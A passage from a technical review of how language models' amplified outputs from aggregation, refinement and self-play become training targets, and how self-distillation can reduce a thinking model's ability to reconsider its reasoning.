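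Venkatraman and colleagues found that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a model perform worse in Recursive Self-Aggregation. They trained Qwen3-4B to solve mathematics problems and puzzles directly, and the trained model then did worse with aggregation than the original model on four of five benchmarks. They attribute this to the model having trained on problems alone, while aggregation prompts also contain candidate solutions. When they included four candidate solutions in half of the training prompts, the trained model beat the original on every benchmark except AIME 2025, including one on programming, which was not in the training data.

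This harm does not always occur. In the table above, ordinary reinforcement learning raised the eight-billion-parameter model's score with notes by 13 points on AIME 2024. The outcomes may differ because of the models' starting points, since Qwen3-4B had already been instruction-tuned and was a strong reasoner for its size. But the eight-billion-parameter model's score from a single trace rose by more, 20 points, so the advantage of using notes shrank from 15 points to eight. Some shrinkage is natural as scores rise, but training can still improve a model's direct answers and leave less for the next amplification to add.

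### When further steps stop helping

Venkatraman and colleagues measured how often a population of solutions contained at least one correct answer, and how often a randomly chosen member was correct. On mathematics problems, the share of populations with a correct answer stayed fairly stable from step to step, while the share of correct members rose towards it. Aggregation therefore mostly spread correct answers already in the first batch and found few new ones. On programming problems, the share of populations with a correct answer fell by 6–8%, so some correct solutions were lost. A larger population is more likely to include a correct answer from the start, which can make up for spreading it more slowly.

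In *Rethinking Thinking Tokens*, extra computation had a similarly uneven effect on the four hard problems that Gemini 2.5 Flash had failed. Adding a round and doubling the number of first drafts helped on only one of them, where successful runs rose from seven to ten out of 16.

In *Towards Better Exploration in Sequential Test-Time Scaling*, Rance, Pizzati and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for such plateaus. They grouped answers by the similarity of their reasoning and looked for attractors, which they defined as groups that a run has less than a 10% chance of leaving at the next step. They tested three refinement methods with three open models on three sets of mathematics problems and games. On average, 53.8% of runs had entered an attractor within three refinement steps, and runs that entered one made little further progress.

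Getting stuck on an answer is harmless if the answer is right. One problem is to find the smallest n such that, in any convex polygon with 1,001 sides, the total length of any n diagonals is at least that of the remaining diagonals. One run gave the correct answer, 499,000, at the start and kept repeating it. Another corrected an error or two in its first three attempts, then in the fourth settled on a long, false argument that a regular polygon must be the worst case.

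Rance and colleagues estimated how often this does damage by comparing pairs of runs on the same question. In 15.4% of the pairs that ended in attractors, one run had settled on only wrong answers and the other had not. So at least 7.7% of attractors were wrong on questions the model could have got right. About three quarters of runs ended in an attractor, so escaping the bad ones would raise accuracy by at least 5.8 points. The true figure could be higher because the estimate excludes pairs in which both runs were stuck on wrong answers.

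One way to escape an attractor is to switch models. The researchers sent each call to one of the three models at random, on the theory that different models get stuck in different places. The share of runs that entered an attractor early was 21.2 percentage points lower with this mixture than with GPT-OSS-120B, the strongest model, alone. With the mixture, refinement found correct answers to 3.3 percentage points more of the problems than the same number of independent attempts did. Refinement with GPT-OSS-120B alone had no consistent advantage over independent attempts.

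On one olympiad problem, a wrong answer from the much weaker Gemma 3 12B helped GPT-OSS-120B correct its own. GPT-OSS-120B kept answering 17,424, the 132nd square number, while Gemma often answered 132. When GPT-OSS-120B had to reconcile the two, it found that it had wrongly included even numbers and answered 263. At the next step it reached the correct answer, 69,169, which is the 132nd odd square.

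The same disturbance can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. A fixed mixture of models found more correct answers during a run than GPT-OSS-120B alone, but was less accurate at the end. Starting with a mixture and gradually shifting to the strongest model gave a net gain of about two points. Rance and colleagues did not test frontier models. On ARC-AGI-1, the predecessor of ARC-AGI-2, they found that runs got stuck early much less often, with between 8% and 26% of single-model runs entering an attractor by the fourth version. Refinement may keep working for longer on puzzles of this kind because they supply examples on which a model can test its rule.

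Coding agents show a related pattern, although their steps are actions such as editing files or running tests rather than new drafts. According to *SWE-Lego* (2026), allowing more turns helps most when the limit is low. Once that benefit levels off, further gains come mainly from running several attempts in parallel and choosing among them.

### Changing the model during the search

If a model keeps returning to the same mistake, another option is to train it while it works on the problem. Yoshiyama, Ashirmatov and colleagues (2026) do this in *Test-Time Self-Play* without checking any answers to the problem itself. They add two small sets of trainable parameters to a frozen model, Qwen3-8B. The model uses one set as a proposer, writing practice problems related to the target problem, each with a reference program and tests. It uses the other as a solver, attempting these problems and earning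 a reward for passing the tests.

The proposer's reward for a practice problem is 1 − 2|p − ½|, where p is the fraction of the solver's attempts that succeed. The reward is highest when the solver succeeds half the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. This keeps the practice near the limit of the solver's ability. In one target problem, for example, the solver is given a list of numbers and must find, for each number, the largest divisor it shares with at least K − 1 other numbers in the list. The practice problems covered three steps that together make up a solution: finding a number that divides at least K entries, counting how many entries each divisor divides, and finding the largest suitable divisor of each entry.

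The test used programming problems from 2025 that Qwen3-8B solved in some attempts, but fewer than 70%. With no verifier for the target problem, self-play raised the share of correct submissions by 35 percentage points, mostly in the first ten training steps. The main alternative, a vote that grouped programs by their outputs, did slightly better than self-play when the correct group was the largest. When the correct group was the second largest, the vote did much worse, and self-play did better than it.

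Self-play gained almost nothing on problems that the original model solved in at most 10% of attempts. A strong verifier was more useful on these problems because it could pick out the rare correct program from many samples. Self-play therefore makes a model more reliable at things it can sometimes do, much as aggregation does. It also takes a lot of compute, because training starts again for every target problem.

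### Open-ended tasks

Few of these studies include essays or legal arguments, which have no final answer that a program can check. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems from 11 fields. Mathematics made up about a third of the problems, the humanities and social sciences 19%, and law 14%. GPT-4.1 graded each answer against that problem's checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and an answer passed only if it met all of them. The models could revise up to four times and stop sooner if they judged the answer satisfactory.

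Without guidance, revision had almost no effect. From the first answer to the fifth, the change in pass rate ranged from −2.5 to +2.6 points, depending on the model. As of November 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest final score, rising from 29.5% to 31.3%, while GPT-5 rose from 27.5% to 29.1%. When the experimenters told models which criteria they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4%.

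Most of the difficulty therefore seems to be in finding what is wrong. Giving Gemini 2.5 Pro the criteria, without explaining how to meet them, raised its score from 29.5% to 70.7% in a single revision. When models received feedback on only half of the criteria, they fixed those points and made little progress on the others. Ordinary feedback would help less, because the checklist here is also the marking scheme, and a criterion can give away part of the answer. But the results suggest that an amplification procedure for open-ended work needs some source of specific criticism. In Christiano's scheme, the person's choice of subquestions could provide it.

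DeepSeek-R1, which learned during training to check its own reasoning, did no better than the other models. Its reasoning became 69.7% shorter after the first answer, and it mostly confirmed that its earlier work was consistent instead of looking for a new approach. Law was a partial exception to the general pattern. Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points in law and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0, while both improved little in mathematics. GPT-5 improved in mathematics but not much in law, so the subject alone does not determine whether unguided revision helps.

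## How does an amplified answer become a training target?

An amplification procedure may produce eight drafts, two sets of notes and a final solution for a single question, so the developers have to decide what the model should learn from. Their choice is the training target, which the model is trained to match or maximise. It can be the final answer, the reasoning behind it, a score, or a probability for every token.

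Here x is the question, z is the working state the procedure built up, and ŷ is the answer it gave. The student is a policy π_θ with parameters θ, and π_θ(y | x) is the probability that it outputs y given x.

### Imitating the final answer

The simplest option keeps ŷ and discards z. Averaged over many questions, training minimises

L(θ) = −log π_θ(ŷ | x)

which makes the student more likely to give ŷ immediately after reading x. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, tested this at Meta, with the open model Llama-2-70B-chat as both teacher and student. The title borrows psychologists' names for fast, automatic thinking (System 1) and slow, deliberate thinking (System 2). Here, System 2 covers any method in which the model writes intermediate text before it answers.

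The researchers trained the model without giving it the correct answers. On most tasks, they ran the slow method several times per question, trained on the majority answer, and dropped questions that had no majority. For the task of judging which of two responses was better, they ran the method with the responses in both orders and kept only the cases where the same response won both times. The table shows accuracy in percent, or agreement with human judges for the judging task.

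| Task | Slow method | Direct answer | Slow method's score | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joining the last letters of words | Rephrase the question, then answer | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 |
| Tracking coin flips | Rephrase the question, then answer | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 |
| Trivia with a biased opinion in the prompt | Rewrite the prompt without the bias, then answer | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 |
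| Judging two responses | Score each on several criteria, then average | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 |
| School mathematics problems | Reason step by step | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 |

On three of the five tasks, the student did better than the method it learned from. The most surprising result is last letters, where the teacher was wrong more than half the time. Voting removed many of the teacher's mistakes, and the correct answers all follow one simple rule, which is presumably easier to learn than scattered errors. Without this filter, the student reached 87.5%. When the researchers instead trained the model on its own direct answers, filtered the same way, it reached 69.5%, so the slow method helped beyond the effect of filtering.

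The student generated four tokens per comparison, compared with about 2,100 for the slow judging method. The student was also less likely to change its verdict when the order of the responses was reversed, probably because the filter had removed every example in which the teacher did so.

The clear failure was in mathematics. About 57% of the training answers were correct, so a student that had learned to reproduce them should have scored near that. It scored 7.1%, about the same as the model answering directly with eight example questions and answers in its prompt. Solving a problem with several steps requires intermediate results, and this student had nowhere to write them down. Yu and colleagues mention another method that removes the written steps gradually during training. It works much better than removing them all at once but still doesn't match written reasoning.

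The filter removes questions on which the slow method gives inconsistent answers. These are likely to be the hard ones, so the student trains mostly on questions the slow method already answers reliably. The filter also fails to catch any mistake the slow method makes every time.

### Imitating the reasoning

A second option keeps the reasoning. Let u be the trace followed by the answer, and uₜ its t-th token. The loss becomes

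L(θ) = −Σₜ log π_θ(uₜ | x, u₁, …, uₜ₋₁)

The student can now learn a procedure and apply it to new questions, though it has to write the procedure out each time. The small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 were trained this way. The loss still ignores the other continuations to which the teacher gave substantial probability at each point. After parallel amplification, the developers must also choose a text for the student to imitate, because eight drafts and their notes do not form a single trace.

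During training the student always continues the teacher's text, but afterwards it has to continue its own. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, connect this problem to older research on learning by imitation. If the student makes errors at a small rate ε on the teacher's path, its total error over T steps can grow in proportion to εT² in the worst case, so doubling the length of the task can quadruple the total. This can happen because one early error may put the student in a situation that no example covers, where it may keep making errors until the end.

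A student can also pick up the teacher's style without the ability behind it. In *CoT-Proxy*, Kopiczko, Blankevoort and Asano (2026) tested how much of the trace a student needs. Their teacher, Qwen3.6-27B, was a separate, stronger model, not an amplified copy of the student. The students were thinking models, language models trained to write a long reasoning trace before answering. They learned to operate everyday apps for a user (AppWorld) and to fix reported problems in software (SWE-bench Verified).

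One group of students imitated the teacher's full reasoning and its actions, another imitated only the actions, and a third imitated the actions and a summary of at most two sentences explaining each action. A second term in the loss kept all the students close to their original behaviour on unrelated prompts. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

| Student | Training target | AppWorld | SWE-bench Verified |
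|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Before training | 7.3 | 2.7 |
| | Reasoning and actions | 29.2 | 3.9 |
| | Actions only | 17.9 | 5.5 |
| | Summaries and actions | 34.5 | 15.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | Before training | 11.5 | 5.8 |
| | Reasoning and actions | 27.8 | 21.1 |
| | Actions only | 25.4 | 14.3 |
| | Summaries and actions | 29.8 | 21.7 |

The Qwen students learned a good deal from actions alone, whereas Llama had learned nothing about mathematics from final answers alone. Discarding the teacher's reasoning probably did less harm to the Qwen students because they could still reason in their own way before acting, while Llama had to answer at once.

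The small student improved most when trained on summaries. The large one did about as well with summaries as with full reasoning, given the variation between runs. Training on full traces also seems to have made the students long-winded on AppWorld, where the small student exhausted its token budget in about 20% of runs, compared with about 3% after training on summaries. Summaries are also more practical, because companies often hide their models' full reasoning. Kopiczko and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's AppWorld score from 7.3% to 48.2% using only the actions and summaries available from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

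### Rewarding agreement with the answer

Imitation prescribes the text that the student must write. With a reward, the student writes its own text and training makes high-scoring text more likely. If o is a rollout, meaning one complete output sampled from the model, training maximises the average reward

J(θ) = E[R(o, ŷ)], with o sampled from π_θ(· | x)

The simplest reward is 1 if the rollout's final answer matches ŷ and 0 otherwise. When ŷ is known to be correct, this is a verifiable reward. In amplification, ŷ is the amplified policy's best guess, often the majority answer among the student's own rollouts. The student can learn any way of reaching ŷ, but because the reward depends only on the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

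*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote rewards push a model towards whichever answer it already gives most often. Suppose a model answers A in 60% of its rollouts and B in 40%. A will usually win the vote, so training rewards A until the model gives no other answer. The model then gets the question right without a vote if A is correct, but if B is correct, it stops giving the right answer it used to reach 40% of the time.

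A model's rollouts can also agree because they all give the same wrong answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B after 846 steps of training on science questions. In one, the model correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, and in the other it derived the right formula for the top speed of a wheel. In both, it then gave 0 as its final answer. All its rollouts received the full reward because they all ended in 0.

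This kind of training often helps at first and collapses later, according to *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026). One safeguard detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority takes over, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers. According to *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026), the conditions under which such training works remain unsettled as of October 2026, and some of the gains may come from contaminated benchmarks.

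### Compute as Teacher

A vote also needs answers that match exactly, and two good pieces of medical advice rarely do. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, describe a way to reward such answers, which they first posted in September 2025 and revised in May 2026. One training step works as follows:

1. The current policy writes eight rollouts in response to a question.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads the rollouts and merges them into one reference answer.
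3. The frozen copy writes a rubric from the reference, made up of at least five yes-or-no criteria.
4. A separate model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, checks every rollout against every criterion.
5. Reinforcement learning makes the rollouts that met more criteria than average more likely, and the others less likely.

The frozen copy does not see the question in the second step, so that it has to combine the rollouts and cannot simply make a ninth attempt. With n criteria, the reward for rollout i is

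Rᵢ = (number of criteria met) / n

and the strength of the update depends on its advantage over the other rollouts,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / (their standard deviation)

One of the paper's examples is a user who asks how to manage mildly raised blood pressure. The reference answer recommends dietary changes, exercise and a medical follow-up. Under the rubric, a response should acknowledge the user's symptoms, suggest lifestyle changes, recommend seeing a healthcare provider, avoid giving a definite diagnosis, and have an empathetic tone. A rollout that gives a definite diagnosis but meets the other four criteria gets a reward of 0.8. Whether the model learns to write more answers like it depends on the other rollouts. Its advantage is +1 if the eight rewards average 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, but −1 if they average 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.1.

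The main test used HealthBench, a set of 5,000 healthcare conversations with scoring criteria written by physicians. The researchers held out 500 conversations and trained on most of the others without the physicians' criteria.

| Model | Before training | Merging eight rollouts, no training | Imitating merged answers | Compute as Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
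| Qwen 3 4B | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.38 |

Llama gained the most, about 30% relative to its starting score. The trained models also did better than using the original model to merge rollouts, although Qwen's lead is within the margin of error. A trained model uses about one ninth of the compute when answering, because it writes one response, while merging requires eight rollouts and a ninth output to combine them. A student can overtake its first references because the references improve during training, as its better rollouts give the frozen copy better material to merge.

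Reinforcement learning beat imitation for all three models. Llama scored 0.38 with reinforcement learning. When it imitated the merged answers, it scored 0.28, no better than before training. Jayalath and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning generalising better from limited data. But the imitation runs also used different training settings and did not use GPT-4o during training. In the reinforcement learning runs, GPT-4o decided which rollouts met each criterion, so the training signal came partly from GPT-4o. GPT-4o also marked the final test, using the physicians' criteria.

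The choice of judge does matter. In a separate comparison, which used a different model to grade the test, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.48 after training with itself as the judge and 0.54 after training with the larger Llama 3.3 70B as the judge.

The merged answer may contribute less than the method's name suggests. Llama's score rose from 0.29 to 0.38 when the frozen copy wrote rubrics with the merged answer, but it still reached 0.34 when the copy wrote them from the question alone, so more than half of the gain did not depend on amplification. Having the judge score separate criteria seems to have mattered more. When the judge decided only whether each rollout was equivalent to the reference, Llama fell to 0.18. Physicians' rubrics gave 0.40, close to the 0.38 from the model's own. Developers can also derive criteria from written principles, which people choose in advance.

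A longer response has more chances to satisfy each criterion in a rubric, so the researchers penalised HealthBench responses of more than 750 tokens to discourage padding. The rubric may also reward rollouts for repeating a medical error if the merged answer contains one.

For mathematics, the method replaces the rubric with a check that the rollout's final answer matches the merged answer. Llama's accuracy rose from 42% to 56% on 500 competition problems, which were used for both training (without answers) and testing. Training on a majority vote instead raised it to 53%. On about 1% of questions, merging gave a correct answer even though all eight rollouts were wrong, which no vote among them could do.

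Repeating this process eventually stops improving the model. When the researchers merged eight rollouts from a trained model, the result was hardly better than a single rollout, because the rollouts mostly agreed and merging had few differences to resolve. If all eight also meet the same number of criteria, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal. As in Expert Iteration, the student's gains are limited by how much better the teacher's answers are than its own. Once the student writes much the same answer every time, that difference disappears, even if a better answer exists.

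### Matching token probabilities

A reward condenses several hundred tokens into one number. The most detailed kind of target gives the student a probability for every possible next token. Write cₜ for the question and the text so far, and q(a | cₜ) for the teacher's probability that token a comes next. The loss is

L(θ) = −Σₜ Σₐ q(a | cₜ) log π_θ(a | cₜ)

Suppose the teacher, partway through a solution, gives a probability of 0.6 to "multiply" and 0.3 to "factorise". A student trained on these probabilities learns that both steps are reasonable and that "multiply" is more so, while a written trace would have shown it only one of them. To train this way, developers need access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models normally have to share a vocabulary.

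Designers also have to decide whether the teacher or the student writes the training text. In on-policy distillation, the student writes it and the teacher supplies target probabilities for each token. If the student makes a mistake in the third line of a proof, the teacher's probabilities show how to continue from that line, which the teacher's own solution might never reach. This addresses the problem of errors building up when the student has to continue from text unlike its training examples.

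In the self-teaching form, a single model plays both roles. The teacher is the current model or an earlier copy, and its only necessary advantage is privileged context, meaning information such as a worked solution that it sees during training and the student does not. With c for this context and y for the student's response, Song and Zheng give the objective as

L_self(θ) = E[ Σₜ D( q(· | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ‖ π_θ(· | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) ) ]

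where D measures how far apart two distributions are. The student first answers x without help. The teacher then goes through the same response with c in its prompt and gives its probabilities at each token. Training holds these fixed and moves the student's probabilities towards them. The context can exist beforehand, as a worked solution does, or come from the attempt itself, as the report of a failed software test does. It can also be the notes from an amplification procedure, in which case the student learns to respond as if it had already read them.

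The choice of D matters when the student cannot match the teacher exactly. Suppose the teacher divides its probability equally between two ways of solving a problem. Forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has the same effect as the loss above, penalises the student for giving either one too little probability, so the student may spread its probability over both methods and poor mixtures of them. Reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence penalises the student for producing solutions that have low probability under the teacher, so the student tends to concentrate on one method.

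Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, used the reverse form to train a model on lessons from its own work. The model solved problems and wrote down what it learned from each one, without being told whether its solution was right. These lessons then served as privileged context. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-8B scored 75.0% without lessons and 77.6% with them in its prompt. After training, it scored 79.7% without the lessons in its prompt. When it was trained to imitate text written by the teacher instead, it scored 78.5%.

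The effect was larger in Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes, where Qwen3-4B rose from 9.4% to 48.4% with the lessons in its prompt and to 53.9% after training. For Sokoban, however, the researchers first tested the lessons and chose the best set. The form of the context matters too. Song and Zheng note that in the same work, putting raw solution traces in the prompt made the model worse at mathematics, whereas lessons drawn from them helped.

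Several successors to System 2 distillation focus on the harness, the prompts and code that organise a model's work. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) uses a model that drafts and then verifies, or plans and then solves, as the teacher for the same model working without those stages. *Harness-Zero* (2026) instead trains a model to work in a simpler harness. The model kept an average of 82.3% of the behaviours specific to the richer harness and used 27% to 86% fewer tokens per task.

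Targets can also come from several teachers. In *MAD-OPD* (2026), two teachers debate for two rounds, then each gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 that is used to weight its contribution to the target. The formula keeps the weights fairly even. Scores of 90 and 60 give weights of 57% and 43%, and scores of 100 and 0 give 73% and 27%. This prevents a confident teacher from determining the target alone, but it also means that a teacher with a score of 0 still supplies more than a quarter of the target.

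A common failure arises because the teacher has to continue text it would not have written. Song and Zheng report that a fixed teacher becomes less accurate at finishing mathematics solutions as the student's part gets longer. Its guidance is therefore least reliable after a long mistaken passage, where the student needs it most. Privileged context brings further risks, such as weakening the student's habit of checking its own work.

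A version of the method that needs less computation scores only the token that the student chose. If the student gave that token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.02, training makes it less likely, but the score contains no information about which token should replace it. The loss can also fall without any real learning. In one early method, students quickly began to write repetitive, very short or meaningless responses unless training included safeguards against this.

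Token probabilities also carry no information about whether the final answer is right. A teacher may approve of nearly every token in a solution that fails. Developers can combine the two kinds of signal by maximising

E[r(x, y)] − λ E[ Σₜ D(teacher ‖ student) ]

where r is a reward for the outcome and λ sets the weight of the teacher's guidance. Alternatively, they can use distillation first and rewards afterwards. In one comparison that Song and Zheng describe, this order worked better than combining the signals on logic tasks, with a smaller advantage or none in mathematics.

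### Training on traces at test time

All of these targets serve to improve a model for later questions. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*, instead train a model on several reasoning traces for the question it is about to answer. The traces, usually eight, come from other models. The main model stays frozen, and training changes only an adapter φ, a small set of added parameters. A few training steps reduce

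L_inner(φ) = −Σₖ Σₜ log π_φ(Rₖ,ₜ | x, Rₖ,₁, …, Rₖ,ₜ₋₁)

where Rₖ,ₜ is token t of trace k. The adapted model then answers the question without seeing the traces.

The inner loss is ordinary imitation, which should teach a model to repeat the mistakes in its traces. Wu and colleagues avoid this by training the adapter's starting point beforehand. For each practice problem they run the inner steps, measure

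L_outer = −log π_φ′(y* | x)

where φ′ is the adapter after those steps and y* is a good solution from a frontier model, and change the starting point to reduce this loss. The adapter thus starts from a point at which imitating a mixed set of traces leads to a good solution. The practice set contained 12,810 mathematics problems.

On questions where all eight traces were wrong, Qwen3-4B scored 22.6 percentage points higher with consolidation than with the best alternative way of combining traces, averaged over ten benchmarks. The advantage was 10.6 points for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B. One alternative was trained on the same problems and frontier solutions but read the traces in its prompt, so the solutions alone cannot explain the difference. But both models scored another four to five points higher when they ignored the traces and reasoned on their own for up to 16,000 tokens. When up to three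 of the eight traces were correct, consolidation beat this longer reasoning by 7 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 10 points for Qwen3-4B.

Consolidating eight traces scored 35.4%, while a majority vote among 18 scored 22.6% despite using 1.5 times as much compute. The comparison disadvantages voting because the researchers had excluded questions on which at least half of the traces were correct.

Two further tests suggest that the method does combine reasoning from different traces. When the researchers trained a separate adapter on each trace and took a vote among the eight answers, accuracy was 10.3 points lower, so the traces need to shape the same parameters. In the other test, they used questions on which at least half the traces were correct, and swapped the final answers so that most became wrong while the reasoning stayed the same. Consolidation lost between 5 and 17 points, while models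 that read the traces in their prompts lost as much as 64, which suggests that these models had largely been counting answers.

The method resets the adapter to the same starting point for every question, so nothing the model learns from one set of traces helps it with the next. Like test-time self-play, the method has to repeat its training each time.

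## Does the trained model keep its ability to deliberate?

After a round of training, a model should give better direct answers and still improve on them when applied many times. Otherwise, the next amplification adds little and the loop stops making progress. AlphaGo Zero was partly protected against this because its search was a separate program that training never altered. But in a language model, the habit of noticing and revisiting doubtful steps depends on the same parameters as the direct answers, so training that improves the answers can weaken the habit.

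Shorter reasoning chains save computation, and Deep Cogito, a company that trains models with a version of this loop, presents them as a benefit. But a model may also reason briefly because it has stopped checking its work, and then a larger token budget no longer helps it.

### Training with a teacher that has seen the solution

In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) tested how thinking models are affected by self-distillation, the form of on-policy distillation in which the teacher is a copy of the student. The teacher's prompt included a worked solution to each problem, which the student did not see. These solutions came from a dataset, but the final draft from an amplification procedure could be used instead.

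Five models each trained on 15,000 mathematics problems, writing at most 4,096 tokens per attempt. Each model then answered 30 problems from each of AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, 16 times per problem, with a limit of 38,912 tokens per answer. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Before training | After training, main run | After training, mean of three runs |
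|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.2 | 30.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 59.1 | 53.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.5 | 57.8 | 57.8 |
| Qwen3-4B-Think-2507 | 72.0 | 68.3 | 68.1 |
| OLMo-7B-Think | 61.2 | 60.4 | 59.8 |

All 15 runs ended below the original model, although OLMo's drop is small enough to be chance.

The damage depended on how long the models could think. With a limit of 4,096 or 8,192 tokens, the trained models did about as well as the originals or better, so a developer who tested only at 8,192 tokens could have recorded an improvement. The trained models' advantage shrank as the limit rose, and at 32,000 tokens and above they did no better than the originals, and sometimes worse. Their average answer was 15,391 tokens long, down from 19,395 before training.

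The teacher, which was the original model with the solution in its prompt, also wrote much shorter answers, but its accuracy stayed high because it could use the solution. The student learned to write short answers without having the solution.

Kaur and colleagues also ran a procedure close to one round of amplification and distillation. They first trained a model to revise its own answers, then used self-distillation to teach it to give answers like the revised ones directly. An instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B, which answers without a long reasoning trace, rose from 44.0% to 55.3% after the revision training and to 57.9% after distillation. The thinking version rose from 61.1% to 62.2% after the revision training, but distillation lowered it to 58.9%, below its starting score.

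### Ruling out simpler explanations

The 4,096-token cap is one possible cause of the damage, since a model trained only on short attempts might lose the ability to write long ones. To test this, the researchers replaced the self-teacher with an ordinary larger teacher, Qwen3-8B, and kept the cap. Qwen3-1.7B rose from 37.2% to 39.2%, though chance could just about explain a gain of that size. When the larger teacher also had the worked solution in its prompt, the student reached only 35.0%. The cap and the method were the same in both cases, so neither can explain the difference. The cap may still make the damage worse, since the researchers lacked the resources to train on attempts as long as those in the test.

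In another control, the self-teacher's prompt contained the final answer but not the working. The students gained less at short limits but stayed much closer to the original models at long ones. The harm therefore grew with how much of the solution the teacher was given.

Switching off thinking during training removed almost all of the harm. Qwen3-4B fell from 59.1% to 53.2% when it trained on its reasoning traces, but scored 59.0% when it trained on answers written without them. Both versions used thinking in the test. The damage therefore came from applying the teacher's probabilities to the long reasoning, not from bad problems or solutions.

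A teacher without a solution can also make the trained model worse. When the researchers only told the teacher to be concise, the trained Qwen3-8B wrote shorter answers and again did worse than the original model at long output limits.

### How the solution discourages second thoughts

The proposed mechanism shows up in the score of each token the student writes. Let x be the problem, c the worked solution and yₜ the student's next token. The score is

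rₜ = log π_T(yₜ | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log π_S(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where π_T is the teacher and π_S the student. Song and Zheng explain that a positive score reinforces the token and a negative score suppresses it.

In one attempt, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "But wait" while trying to find the radius of a circle tangent to two concentric circles. The larger teacher, which had the solution in its context, scored "But" at −1.96 and "wait" at −4.97, so it gave "wait" less than a hundredth of the student's probability. The attempt ended in a wrong answer, so the student did need to reconsider. In another attempt, which reached the right answer, the same teacher scored one "but" at −12.70 and a "Maybe" at −1.64. Without the solution, the same teacher tended to support tokens like these.

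When the teacher has the solution in its prompt, the next step is usually easy to predict. Worked solutions seldom continue with "wait", so the teacher reasonably gives that word a low probability. But this probability is misleading for a student without the solution, which may need the word to begin the check that uncovers a mistake.

Kaur and colleagues looked for the same effect at every position in a trace. They called a position a fork if the teacher gave no token a probability of 25% or more, and a lock if one token had more than 65%. For the thinking version of Qwen3-4B, adding the full solution to the teacher's prompt cut the median share of forks from 8.3% to 3.5% and raised the share of locks from 69% to 77%. For an instruction-tuned version, the shares stayed near 6% and 78% regardless of the prompt. This may be why self-distillation harms such models less.

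The trained students also used such words less often. Qwen3-1.7B used "wait" 3.85 times per 1,000 tokens before training, 3.79 times after learning from the ordinary larger teacher, and 2.54 times after learning from the same teacher when it was given the solution. The rates changed much less across the five self-distilled models, where words that signal backtracking fell from 6.45 to 6.29 per 1,000 tokens.

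Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that this suppression causes the loss of accuracy. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tests this more directly by fine-tuning models on 800 of their own traces, all with correct answers but no expressions of uncertainty. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B fell from 80.0% to 43.3% on AIME 2024, and four other models also got worse. The paper compares these models with their versions before fine-tuning, so the fine-tuning itself may account for part of the drop. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) raises the related concern that a model that stops expressing doubt may give wrong answers confidently.

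However, getting the model to use words such as "wait" and "maybe" again does not restore its ability to deliberate. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Thinking Collapse in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) reproduced the drop with Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 38.1% to 33.9%. They then turned off the training signal at the half of tokens where the student was most uncertain, which included 95% of these words. The student used the words as often as it had before training, but its accuracy stayed at 33.9%. Peng and colleagues suggest that turning off the signal also removed the teacher's useful corrections at those tokens.

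Accuracy can also fall without a drop in hesitation words. In a later experiment in *Steering the Teacher* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), self-distillation cut Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 59.4% to 52.5%, while its use of hesitation words barely changed, from 13.7 to 13.9 per 1,000 tokens. Suppressed reconsideration is still a plausible reason for part of the loss, but counting hesitation words is a poor way to detect the damage.

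### What the teacher needs to see

Two studies from August and September 2026 reported that self-distillation improved the same family of models. The most likely reason their results differ from Kaur and colleagues' is that their student models trained mainly on short answers, written without thinking and limited to 1,024 tokens. One of the two, *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (Ichihara, Iwase and colleagues, 2026), tested this directly. Qwen3-1.7B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 49.9% to 55.4% after training on answers written without thinking, but was 49.2% after training with thinking on. Each figure comes from a single training run, though the pattern agrees with Kaur and colleagues' findings.

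The other study, *What Should a Self-Teacher See?* (Tian, Liu and colleagues, 2026), varied how much detail the teacher received. One training problem is to order p = 2³⁰⁰⁹, q = 3²⁰⁰⁶ and r = 5¹⁰⁰³. The table paraphrases the teacher's five contexts for that problem and gives average scores on the same three competitions.

| Teacher's context | For the example problem | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
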